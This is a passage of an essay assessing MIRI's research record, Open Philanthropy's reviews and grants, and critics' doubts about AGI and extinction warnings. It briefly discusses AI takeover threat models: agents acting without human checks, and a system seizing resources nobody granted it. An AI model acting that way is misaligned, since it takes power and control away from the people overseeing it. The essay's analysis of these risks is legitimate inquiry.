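Alexander's side also said that MIRI was working in a field that didn't yet exist. No journal published papers on when machines might become superintelligent, and researchers improving algorithms had no reason to cite such papers. MIRI and Bostrom's institute often cited each other, and Alexander said the same happened in his own specialism, among the three or four teams studying a single psychiatric questionnaire. That is a fair account of how small fields look from outside, but psychiatrists can test a questionnaire on patients, whereas researchers writing about superintelligence have no such test to correct a shared mistake.

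The defence is much weaker for mathematics, which has plenty of journals and referees. MIRI's best-known result at the time, by Christiano and others, was a claimed way around a classic theorem that limits what a logical system can state about its own truth. A respected mathematics blogger had called it potentially interesting, and su3su2u1 thought it looked correct. But MIRI had left it on its website as an unreviewed draft. Alexander accepted that mathematicians ought to see real mathematical results.

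Some rationalists in New York were more combative. They said that universities reward papers, so researchers chase papers instead of progress, and that MIRI was lucky to have donors who spared it this. The complaint has some merit, and Ilya Shpitser, the first commenter under Alexander's post, agreed that counting papers was silly. But he added that writing up a proof for review often exposes serious problems. Another commenter, a research mathematician, said that a "surprising and sad number" of proofs fail between the sketch and the finished document. By not writing up its results, MIRI lost a check on its own work as well as some prestige.

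The MIRI employee's simplest explanation was that MIRI had too few researchers and that Yudkowsky wrote formal papers slowly and had little practice at the academic style. These reasons explain MIRI's publication record but don't make it stronger. The exchange also didn't settle why MIRI's work had so few citations. AI researchers might have read it and found it worthless, or never looked at it, and su3su2u1's figures fit both explanations equally well.

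### Open Philanthropy's reviewers

GiveWell's branch for causes that are hard to measure became the Open Philanthropy Project, with Karnofsky as its executive director. In 2016 Open Philanthropy paid specialists to read MIRI's work. MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy sent the written ones to seven computer science professors and a graduate student, and to four technical advisers of its own: Christiano, Amodei, Jacob Steinhardt and Christopher Olah. One of its programme officers, Daniel Dewey, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research. Then the advisers and staff met for a day to compare impressions.

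The papers were about how an ideal reasoner should deal with problems that it hasn't had time to solve. Four of the five concerned "logical uncertainty". The 10^100th decimal digit of π, for instance, is either 7 or it isn't, and unlimited computing would settle the question. Ordinary probability theory therefore requires a probability of exactly 0 or 1, although a person who can't do the computation would sensibly say about 1 in 10. One paper, *Inductive Coherence*, described a procedure M that takes a statement f and an amount of effort n, and returns an estimate that settles down as the effort grows:

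M(n, f) → Pr(f) as n → ∞

Here Pr obeys the usual rules of probability, and Pr(f) equals 1 if f follows from the axioms of arithmetic.

Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) includes comments on this paper from two outside reviewers. One pointed out that the procedure's running time was doubly exponential in n. If it took 2^(2^n) steps, n = 5 would need about 4 billion steps and n = 6 about 18 billion billion. The reviewer also suspected that nobody could calculate how close an early estimate was to the final one, so someone who had to act soon would learn little from it. This reviewer had glanced at two or three other MIRI papers and thought their authors were clever but had "no real computer science sensibilities", though the reviewer advised taking that remark with a large grain of salt. The other reviewer wanted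 to see natural examples in which the method did better than earlier methods.

One of Open Philanthropy's own advisers raised an objection more directly related to safety. The paper described a system that would eventually reason well, but such a system might still be confidently wrong when it has to act. A system can miss patterns and still be safe if it represents its uncertainty accurately.

Another paper got a much warmer reception. Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar had built software in which one proof-checking program could reason about a second, which could reason about a third, and so on to any chosen depth. MIRI was interested because a future AI might rewrite its own code and need a guarantee that the new version is sound. Gödel's theorems rule out the simplest way of getting one, because a rich logical system cannot prove its own consistency. The outside reviewer called the paper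 exceptionally well written and estimated that about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately, but noted that Fallenstein and Kumar had not yet tried the method on a real self-updating program. One of Open Philanthropy's advisers also found the paper impressive but doubted that the problem would ever arise, expecting AI systems to rely on rules of thumb instead of proving theorems.

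Open Philanthropy concluded that, apart from this paper and one that got mixed reviews, MIRI's work was technically nontrivial but unimpressive. It judged the papers together to be what one might expect from "an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student" over one to three years. The advisers generally didn't think solving the problems MIRI was working on was crucial for safety. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, led to transformative AI within 20 years.

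That criticism is harder to dismiss than su3su2u1's because most of the technical advisers worked on AI safety or cared about it. They shared MIRI's worry but thought MIRI was studying the wrong things. Christiano, however, who had thought about the subject longest, was the most optimistic about MIRI's research. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand it better than the others, though he had worked with MIRI. Open Philanthropy's staff had asked for papers mostly by newer MIRI researchers, partly to keep his collaborations out of the review.

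### Was the review a fair test?

MIRI's staff had warned in advance that reviewers would probably be unimpressed. In Soares's *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* (2016), Soares published the probabilities that he had given Open Philanthropy before seeing any reviews, with the caution that he hadn't thought hard about them:

| Paper | Soares's forecast for outside reviewers (good / middling / bad) | How reviewers received it |
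|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* (Fallenstein and Kumar's software) | 10% / 65% / 25% | Very well |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Without enthusiasm |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% / 35% / 40% | Very mixed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays* | 8% / 57% / 35% | Without enthusiasm |

Soares was broadly right, although he was wrong about the paper that the reviewers liked best. He also told Open Philanthropy that he expected many reviewers not to see what problem MIRI was trying to solve. If lukewarm reviews were likely whether the work was good or bad, they are weak evidence against MIRI, by the same reasoning as Goldman's formula for endorsements. But donors who accept this defence lose one of the few independent checks on MIRI's work, and have to rely more on what MIRI says about itself.

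Yudkowsky's comments from before the review raise the same difficulty. He wrote that progress in AI safety mainly meant seeing a problem clearly, and that a useful solution would probably have a core simple enough to explain in three paragraphs, which would seem obvious to a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem. Some important ideas do look obvious afterwards, but so do many trivial ones, and a reader who can't tell them apart can't use this standard. Soares was more accommodating, and suggested that outsiders would find it easier to judge MIRI's mathematical intuitions as it built up a record of solving or failing to solve its chosen problems.

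Soares accepted much of the detailed criticism. He agreed that *Inductive Coherence* lacked natural examples, but said the slowness of its method didn't matter because MIRI wasn't looking for practical methods. Earlier theories of ideal reasoning could not be computed at all, so a method that ran in doubly exponential time counted as progress. MIRI used logic because it was the simplest setting for studying a reasoner with limited time, not because it expected real AI systems to prove theorems.

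He traced the remaining disagreement to two questions. He thought it would be very hard to align a superhuman AI without a principled understanding of how it reasoned, and he thought basic research could influence which kind of AI people built first. Open Philanthropy's advisers seemed to him more hopeful about alignment without that understanding, but less hopeful that research could have that influence. Later events support the advisers' view of the influence of research. Companies built their leading systems with deep learning, and their engineers still have no principled understanding of how those systems reason. It is still unclear how hard it would be to align a superhuman AI without such an understanding.

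### The grants

Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years but decided against it because of the reviews. It gave $500,000 instead, partly to compensate MIRI's senior staff for the time they had spent on the review. MIRI (2016) described the grant as its largest to date. Open Philanthropy's staff said they might have misjudged the research, since few people were clearly qualified to assess it. They also credited MIRI with writing in depth about the alignment problem as early as 2001, when very few others did, and with inspiring useful work. Their reservations included MIRI's lack of hands-on experience with machine learning, which only one researcher, a recent hire, had, and its habit of undiplomatic communication, which they thought had put some AI researchers off the subject.

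The grant was therefore poor evidence that MIRI's research was good, though a donor who looked only at the amount could easily have mistaken it for an endorsement.

A year later, Open Philanthropy (2017) gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, aiming to cover about half of its budget. The main new evidence was one very positive review of a paper on "logical induction". The anonymous reviewer was a machine-learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety. Logical induction combined two methods that MIRI's researchers had found but had trouble combining. One respected logical relationships between statements, and the other learned from observed patterns, such as the even spread of the digits of π.

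MIRI's *A major grant from the Open Philanthropy Project* (2017) reported that the funder now had a higher opinion of MIRI's technical work. Open Philanthropy had become more confident that the work had a real chance of being extremely valuable, but wrote that its advisers' opinions, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research's value. It also worried less that a large grant would look like a strong endorsement, because by then it had funded other groups in the field.

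One enthusiastic expert is better evidence than none, but the evidence is weaker the more experts Open Philanthropy had approached. If a mediocre paper has a 5% chance of delighting any given researcher, a funder who asks 20 researchers has about a 64% chance of finding at least one who is delighted. Open Philanthropy had been looking for an enthusiastic expert for some time, and said it had previously found nobody comparably qualified who was comparably excited. An outsider should therefore give the review less weight than if Open Philanthropy had chosen one expert in advance and asked only that person.

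In February 2019, a committee at Open Philanthropy recommended another $2,652,500 for MIRI over two years, which brought the total of the three grants to about $6.9 million (*Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)*, 2019).

### Why Karnofsky changed his mind

In 2016, Karnofsky explained his change of view in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*. His doubts in 2012 had relied heavily on MIRI's lack of endorsements. He had assumed that any very important subject would have a community of experts, and that if those experts weren't supporting MIRI, they probably had strong counterarguments they hadn't bothered to publish. His best guess was that the counterargument was his own distinction between tools and agents.

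Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet people who worked on AI. They told him that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in MIRI's subject, or afraid of looking unserious if they discussed it, but didn't necessarily have concrete reasons for dismissing the risk. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Karnofsky thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though clearer and more careful, and he expected AI researchers to ignore or ridicule it. Instead, Russell agreed that there was an alignment problem, many of the book's points seemed new to people in the field, and the published criticisms struck Karnofsky as weak. He didn't see any AI researcher use his argument about tools.

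A conference on AI safety in early 2015 convinced him that the strong hidden counterarguments didn't exist. No academic field specialised in the dangers of advanced AI, and he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom and some of MIRI's staff.

This evidence bears on the question that su3su2u1's citation count had left open, and it suggests that researchers had mostly not looked. But Karnofsky's informants were friends and acquaintances, not a representative sample. The meeting that impressed him was an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico that year, which MIRI had co-organised with the Future of Life Institute, according to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. The Future of Life Institute's open letter followed the meeting. People who attend such a conference are also more likely than their colleagues to take the subject seriously. The absence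 of a good rebuttal shows that experts hadn't refuted MIRI's argument, but it doesn't show that the argument is right.

Karnofsky also gave up much of his technical objection. He had thought it likely that people could read an AI's reasoning and stop it from acting on its own. But deep learning produced systems whose workings were hard to read, and reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful actions, seemed to make agents easier to build than tools. AI companies have since built agents that carry out long tasks by themselves, so MIRI had the stronger argument on this point in 2012.

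Karnofsky's view of MIRI's management improved too, and he came to think that successful people were often too busy with their own work to think carefully about distant risks. He had also grown closer to the effective altruists. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had worked at Bostrom's institute and led the investigation for the 2016 grant, though Karnofsky considered his new social circle a relatively minor factor in why his views changed. He admitted that his new views might be as flawed as his old ones, and said he wouldn't necessarily call a reader unreasonable for holding his earlier position.

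Holden Karnofsky changed his mind about the danger of advanced AI, but in 2016 Open Philanthropy was still unconvinced of the value of MIRI's research, despite working hard to understand the case for it. A donor could therefore believe that MIRI had noticed an important problem before almost anyone else and still doubt that the group was good at solving it.

### MIRI gives up on its research

MIRI's leaders had come close to the reviewers' conclusion by 2020, some years before they turned to policy and public communication. Soares had proposed in 2016 that the test should be whether MIRI's chosen problems were solved, and by that test the outcome was disappointing.

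MIRI's open admission that its research had failed counts in its favour. It had raised millions of dollars for that research, and groups with a financial interest in a programme rarely announce that it isn't going to work. MIRI's leaders took the failure as a further sign that nobody would learn to align a superintelligence soon enough, and concluded that governments had to stop companies from building one. But Open Philanthropy's advisers had expected the research to be of little use because they thought it was the wrong kind. If they were right, its failure is only weak evidence that alignment is too hard for anyone.

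The turn to the public also reversed an earlier decision. Muehlhauser's 2013 strategic plan had reduced MIRI's outreach so that it could concentrate on mathematics, and a year later he proposed leaving most outreach to other groups, including both Bostrom's institute and the Future of Life Institute. Outreach was the only thing that su3su2u1 and Alexander had both thought MIRI was good at.

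## Do critics doubt that general AI is possible?

MIRI's public campaign depends on a claim its founders have made since 2000, that machines can match human intellect and then far exceed it. Many critics reject the warnings because they doubt this claim, and so see no need to discuss alignment. But people who say they don't believe in AGI may mean that nobody could ever build it, that present methods won't produce it, that it is too distant to matter, or that the idea of general intelligence is confused. Someone can believe one of these and reject the rest, and each would damage the advocacy groups' case in a different way.

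### Impossible in principle

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the most ambitious of these doubts in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. They first made the argument in a 2022 book. They accept that the mind is physical, but argue that computers can only run algorithms, which implement mathematical models. Human intelligence, they say, comes from a complex system, a living body in its natural and social surroundings, and mathematics can model such systems only partially and for limited purposes. They conclude that no program can reproduce general intelligence, however fast the computer.

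The formal part of their argument concerns ergodicity. In an ergodic process, the average over one long history equals the average over all possible histories, so a long record of the past is a fair guide to the future. Landgrebe and Smith illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth each round by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. The average across all players grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6) / 2 = 1.05, but a single player who keeps going loses about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with $100, then after 100 rounds the average is about $13,150, while the typical player has 52 cents.

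Machine learning picks a model f that makes small errors on n examples:

R(f) = (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(xᵢ) is from the right answer yᵢ. A low total is a reason to expect good results on new cases only if those cases come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith say that human life never has a fixed distribution, so success in training does not guarantee good results later.

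Landgrebe and Smith also answer two theoretical objections. One is that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain, as mathematicians proved in 1989. But the theorem doesn't show that training will find the right network, and it assumes that there is a fixed function to find. The other objection is that the brain is a physical system, and a computer could in principle simulate any finite physical system. They reply that this principle is an unproven conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10^26 particles, which nobody can measure.

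These answers work against anyone who hopes to copy a particular brain, but AI companies aren't trying to do that. The weak premise is that a machine needs an adequate model of a complex system before it can act intelligently inside one. People have no such model either. Landgrebe and Smith themselves say that the brain responds suitably to new situations without preparation, so at least one finite physical object copes with a non-ergodic world. They still need to explain why only a living thing could do this. It isn't enough that a machine has no guarantee of coping with new situations, since people have no such guarantee either.

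A narrower argument comes from van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They accept that human thinking may be a kind of computation but claim to prove that building a system with human-like cognition is computationally intractable. Their proof asks whether a method could study samples of human behaviour and find a program A, of limited length, that satisfies

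Pr[A(s) is in B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε

B_s is the set of things a person might do in situation s, and B is the set of all possible behaviours, so the fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The program has to beat guessing by only a small margin ε. They argue that any method able to find such programs could also distinguish data that a short program predicts perfectly from data that no short program predicts much better than a coin toss, a problem known to be intractable.

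Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that Achieving AGI Using Machine Learning is Intractable*, found a gap in this proof. The intractable problem involves arbitrary data, but human behaviour is highly structured. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules. A method might therefore learn human behaviour and still fail on arbitrary data. If the proof worked, the same steps would show that no machine could learn to classify photographs, which neural networks have done well since 2012. Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is achievable, only that nobody has proved the opposite.

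If AGI were impossible, most of MIRI's case would fail, and a treaty against superintelligence would ban something that nobody could build. A smaller worry would remain. As Swoboda and colleagues point out, people could misuse AI to make a deadly pathogen without any AGI. But few AI researchers seem to think AGI is impossible. In 2025 a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. Its chapter on robots and other embodied systems found "no intrinsic obstacles" so far to human-level performance or beyond (AAAI 2025).

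### The wrong methods

Doubts about present methods are much more common. Their best-known proponent is Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and emeritus professor at New York University who sold an AI company to Uber. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, defines general intelligence as flexible and reliable competence in unfamiliar situations. It argues that language models produce increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations, and that a high score on well-known tasks shows only that the approximation is good. Companies hope that more data and computing power will close the gap. Marcus replies, in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI* (2026), that the "scaling laws" behind this hope are only observed trends, like the steady improvement of computer chips, and can fade.

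The doubters' most quoted figure comes from the association's panel. According to AIhub's *Report on the future of AI research* (2025), the panel's 24 experienced researchers worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025 and drew on a survey of 475 others. The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. More than 60% thought any system approaching human reasoning would have to be at least half symbolic, meaning based on explicit rules and logic. Two-thirds of respondents came from universities. Respondents chose which of the report's topics to answer questions about (only 31% answered those on embodied AI), so those who answered the AGI question may not represent all 475.

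The survey recorded opinion at the start of 2025, when the newest "reasoning" models were a few months old. It also covered only scaling. A researcher could think scaling hopeless and still expect someone to find a better method within ten years.

If Marcus is right, the groups' warning is less urgent but not false. MIRI worried about AGI long before today's methods existed, and its argument about wrong goals doesn't depend on language models. Marcus's doubt is a bigger problem for researchers who study how to align present systems, because their findings might not carry over to whatever replaces them. Stuart Russell, the textbook author who shares MIRI's concern about alignment, also criticises scaling. TechSpot's *Most AI experts say chasing AGI with more compute is a losing strategy* quotes him as calling the investment "misplaced" because companies had made no comparable effort to understand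 what was going on, a complaint close to MIRI's own.

### Too far off

In 2015 the machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng compared fear of killer robots to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The reasoning is that AGI needs discoveries nobody has made, that nobody can design safety measures for an unknown machine, and that the effort would do more good elsewhere. The computer scientist Michael Littman likened early safety work to engineering airbags before anyone had thought of cars. Vemir Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, who catalogue such arguments to rebut them, reply that safety measures may take longer to develop than AGI itself. They also quote a response to Ng's comparison, that people are already spending huge sums to get to Mars and should work out what they will breathe there.

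AI's history gave Ng's side some support. The field had overpromised several times and lost its funding and reputation as a result. AAAI recalls that researchers learned to avoid speculating about the future and left that to philosophers such as Bostrom.

The best recent evidence on dates is the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), which surveyed AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and others in April and May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that AGI would exist before 2100. Assuming it does, the experts' median date for its arrival was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting events, also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047. Multiplying the experts' median estimates gives an overall chance of AGI of roughly 20% by 2039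 and 40% by 2050.

Those dates are based on a demanding definition. The system must be on sale, cost no more than five times as much as human labour, and outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. More than half of the panel must also agree that it exists. An AI that could take over AI research might arrive years before one that beats top lawyers and architects at an acceptable price, so 2050 is not an estimate of when the danger would begin.

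The panel may also have underestimated the pace of progress. It forecast the longest software task, measured in hours of expert human work, that an AI could complete 80% of the time on a test by the evaluator METR. The record stood at 1.5 hours on 20 April, and the median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported just over 3 hours for Anthropic's Mythos model. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* tracks individual forecasters, and its 2023-2026 chart shows that everyone who revised a date between January and April 2026 moved it closer. In 2025 only one person had moved a date closer. Dates that change this readily with new model releases are less reliable than their precision suggests.

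If general AI is still decades away, that would weaken the demand for an immediate halt more than the case for preparing. The year 2050 is only 24 years away, and MIRI has existed for longer than that.

### A confused target

Some critics think "general intelligence" is too poorly defined to be something anyone could build. In Nautilus' *Looking for Signs of Intelligence in Chatbots* (2026), Hector Zenil of King's College London said that it has no widely accepted definition and that some people treat artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a form of superintelligence. Industry has added to the confusion. R&D World reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, considered himself 70 to 80% of the way to AGI, while Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, thought it had already arrived, by which he meant an AI agent that could create a briefly popular app worth a billion dollars.

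A precise definition does exist. In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined the intelligence of an agent π as

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over possible environments μ. V measures how well the agent achieves its goals in an environment, and K is the length of the shortest program that describes that environment, so simple environments count for more. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite this definition as evidence that the term once had a stable meaning that others have since diluted. The formula shows that the idea is coherent, but it isn't a usable test, because the ranking of two agents can depend on which programming language measures the length, and no computer can calculate K in general.

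Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, made a deeper objection in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021). She argued that human intelligence is bound up with the body, emotions, desires and social life, and she saw no good reason to think that anyone could separate pure problem-solving from the rest. If she is right, the combination MIRI fears, superhuman ability with an inhuman goal, may not be possible. Mitchell drew that conclusion herself in a 2024 interview quoted by Swoboda and colleagues, saying she didn't believe a superintelligent system "wouldn't care about our values". In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), she still held that AI doesn't think or reason like humans.

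But a machine can defeat people without thinking as they do, as Stockfish does at chess. Mitchell could answer that chess is narrow and running a country isn't, which is a fair point and hard to settle in advance. If "AGI" has no definite meaning, predictions of its arrival are worthless, but the groups can still warn about systems that are better than people at hacking, persuasion or AI research.

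### What AI could do by late 2026

ARC-AGI-2 is a set of coloured-grid puzzles. The solver works out from a few examples the rule that turns one grid into another, then applies it to a new grid. François Chollet and colleagues designed the puzzles to test how well a system learns something new, and in May 2025 they reported that OpenAI's o3 scored 3%. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize Foundation results that thezvi quoted.

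Landgrebe and Smith give good reasons to distrust many AI benchmark scores. Some models could reproduce the official solutions to SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems, which suggests that the solutions were in their training data. Leading models scored above 70% on it but only about 23% on a harder successor that drew on private code. However, other flaws make models look worse than they are. Landgrebe and Smith also cite an OpenAI audit of 138 problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed. It found serious flaws in the tests or instructions for 59.4% of them, and some tests rejected correct answers.

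Landgrebe and Smith predicted that AI would be unable to cope with sequences of text that were not in its training material. Six weeks later, in November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked with the company's AI, Claude, to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. No model could have memorised a proof, because none existed. Landgrebe and Smith could reply that mathematics has fixed rules, unlike the open-ended world they have in mind.

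Marcus (2026) gives much the same reply in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, calling the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but stressing that Alpöge had guided the work for months. The result also relied on Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, and on a library of more than two million lines of formal mathematics. Medicine and business have nothing similar. Alpöge agrees that he guided the approach but says, in an account quoted by thezvi, that Claude "far outpaced" him near the end. If Marcus is right that symbolic tools such as Lean made the difference, that supports his old view that language models needed them, but it also means that companies have started to supply them. A month earlier, in *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop* (2026), Marcus had allowed that a new OpenAI system "could be a legitimate step toward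 AGI".

In NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that cars still cannot drive themselves everywhere, though a 17-year-old learns to drive in about 20 hours, and that robots cannot match an eight-year-old. One reader objected that the 17-year-old had already had 17 years of training.

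The sceptics have better evidence from ordinary office work. The research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its staff. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), it reported that no model met the standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher. The models showed poor judgement in this work, where no program can check the answer. They reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.

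This evidence most weakens the claim that AGI is impossible. Nobody can refute a claim about all future machines, but its defenders now have to account for a growing list of things that machines have done. The view that AGI is centuries away has also lost most of its support. Doubt about present methods is weaker too, because the methods have probably improved faster than most of the 2025 respondents expected. But a system that proves a famous conjecture and cannot write an acceptable research report is still not general in Marcus's sense. Mitchell's argument that abilities and values can't be separated is untested because no one has built a capable enough system.

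### Believing in general AI but not in the warnings

For *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* (2023), the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, mostly superforecasters, for eight weeks of reading and argument. Both groups expected AI to exceed humans in more than 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried participants. But the sceptics gave a 0.12% chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by then, while the worried group gave 20%.

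If only such powerful AI could cause the catastrophe, then

P(catastrophe) = P(powerful AI) × P(catastrophe if powerful AI exists)

Dividing each group's medians gives about 0.13% for the sceptics' last term and 23% for the worried group's. Almost all of their disagreement is about what happens after powerful AI arrives. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and killing everyone would remain difficult. They expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future around 2450, while the worried group expected this around 2045. Over the next thousand years, however, the sceptics put the chance of a severely bad outcome from AI at 30%, and the worried group put it at 40%. One sceptic said even a 1% risk was high.

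Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, developed the best-known version of this position in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change factories because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work. They argue that people and institutions likewise adopt capable AI systems at their own pace after they are invented. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish what a system can do from how much power people give it, and they expect familiar safeguards, such as monitoring and limits on access, to keep AI under human control.

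Economic forecasts are consistent with these critics' account. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* surveyed economists, AI company employees, policy researchers, accurate forecasters and the public. The median respondent in each group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030 but annual growth of only 2.5%. Even in a scenario where AI surpasses people at many mental and physical tasks, experts forecast growth of about 4%.

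MIRI disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor most about who controls how quickly AI gains power. Slow adoption protects people if AI gains power only when they choose to use it. It protects them much less if a few companies hand their own research over to AI, which they can do without anyone else's permission, or if a system takes resources that nobody gave it. An outsider choosing between the two views can therefore learn more from how AI companies use their own models than from how quickly hospitals or factories adopt AI.

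Other critics leave AGI out of their argument. As Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct it, the claim that talk of extinction distracts from present harms rests on two premises about hype, lobbying and political attention, and neither is about what AI can do. In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Müller and Spielkamp object that policy now treats a speculative assumption about future AGI as settled, so people discuss how to align AGI instead of what AI they want. They cite Yudkowsky as a pessimistic example. Their criticism fits AI companies better than MIRI or PauseAI, which want governments to prevent superintelligence and so cannot think it inevitable.

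### Credit for being early

The groups deserve some credit, because MIRI's founders took human-level AI seriously when many AI researchers avoided the subject. Anyone who ignored them only because AGI seemed like science fiction should now reconsider. Suppose someone used to put the chance of AGI this century at 20% and the chance that it would end in catastrophe at 5%, for an overall estimate of 1%. If they now put the chance of AGI at 90%, their overall estimate rises to 4.5%. That is a large change, but they have learned nothing about how likely AGI is to end in catastrophe if it is built.

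MIRI was not alone in predicting AGI. Alan Turing expected in 1951 that machines would eventually take control, and the founders of DeepMind and OpenAI bet their careers on AGI. Those companies shared MIRI's prediction but reached nearly the opposite conclusion about whether to build AGI. By Goldman's standard, a shared prediction cannot show which side better understands what comes next.

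## Are the warnings too vague to test?

MIRI and the AI companies agree that human-level AI is achievable. MIRI also claims that a superintelligence built with anything like current methods would kill everyone, and many critics complain that nobody has stated this claim precisely enough to test it. They say the people who make such warnings leave key terms undefined, skip steps between a very capable AI and human extinction, give no date, name no observation that would count against the claim, and don't explain where their probabilities come from.

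### Terms and dates

Both sides often use terms loosely. Bengio, who fears extinction, seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" interchangeably. Joy Buolamwini, who thinks extinction gets too much attention, moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without separating them. Swoboda and colleagues, who collected these examples, would reserve "existential risk" for human extinction, while the advocacy groups usually include any permanent loss of human control. A future in which AI ruled over people but kept them comfortable would be an existential catastrophe only under the groups' definition.

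The journalist Jesse Singal, in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony*, notes that "superintelligence" has no precise definition either. MIRI's rough definition is clear enough for a reader to follow the argument, but a government banning superintelligence would need a more precise one to decide which machines came too close. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reprints a draft treaty that deals with this through a wider ban, covering any work that materially advances towards superintelligence, because nobody knows when further progress would produce it.

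Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental alarm, calls the idea of misalignment "incoherent" because people use the term both when a model obeys a request to make a bioweapon and when it disobeys its instructions and hacks a website to find an answer. But one definition covers both cases, since in each the model does something its makers didn't want. The article also objects that people disagree about whose wishes an AI should serve. That disagreement makes it hard to design an ideal AI, but it matters much less for a warning about extinction, which almost everybody opposes.

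The missing date matters least, because a warning can be conditional. *Book Review*, a sympathetic post on LessWrong, takes the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to mean that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence under anything like present conditions and with anything close to current techniques, though the reviewer would add "probably". Such a claim needs no date, just as someone can call a mushroom deadly without saying when anybody will eat it. People who say that superintelligence is close should give a date, and some have, as in the scenario *AI 2027*.

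In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares predict that a superintelligence built with anything close to current techniques would kill everyone. This is hard to test without knowing which techniques count as close. If a company built a superintelligence in 2035 and nobody died, a defender of the book could say that the company's methods had changed too much to count. Yudkowsky and Soares could prevent this by saying now which changes would take a system outside their claim.

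### Parables and premises

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025), Matthew Barnett, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu accuse Yudkowsky and Soares of offering parables instead of premises, and a theory that no evidence could refute. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to eventually automate all valuable work in the economy, and they would lose a great deal if governments took the advice in Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Under a copy of the essay on an effective altruist forum, Barnett acknowledged that he stood to profit from his views far more than Yudkowsky did. He added that he had been arguing against AI risk since at least 2023, before he had any plan to start an AI company.

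The essay is right about the book's style. Nearly every chapter opens with an allegory or is a story, and one of the three parts is entirely about a fictional AI called Sable. In the chapter on why AIs would have the wrong goals, Barnett and colleagues counted about 800 words of dialogue between two aliens and more than 1,400 about an imaginary company and its AI, "Mink". Critics without a company to protect made similar complaints. Clara Collier wrote in *More Was Possible* that some examples didn't quite make sense and that Yudkowsky and Soares hadn't fully explained some of their premises.

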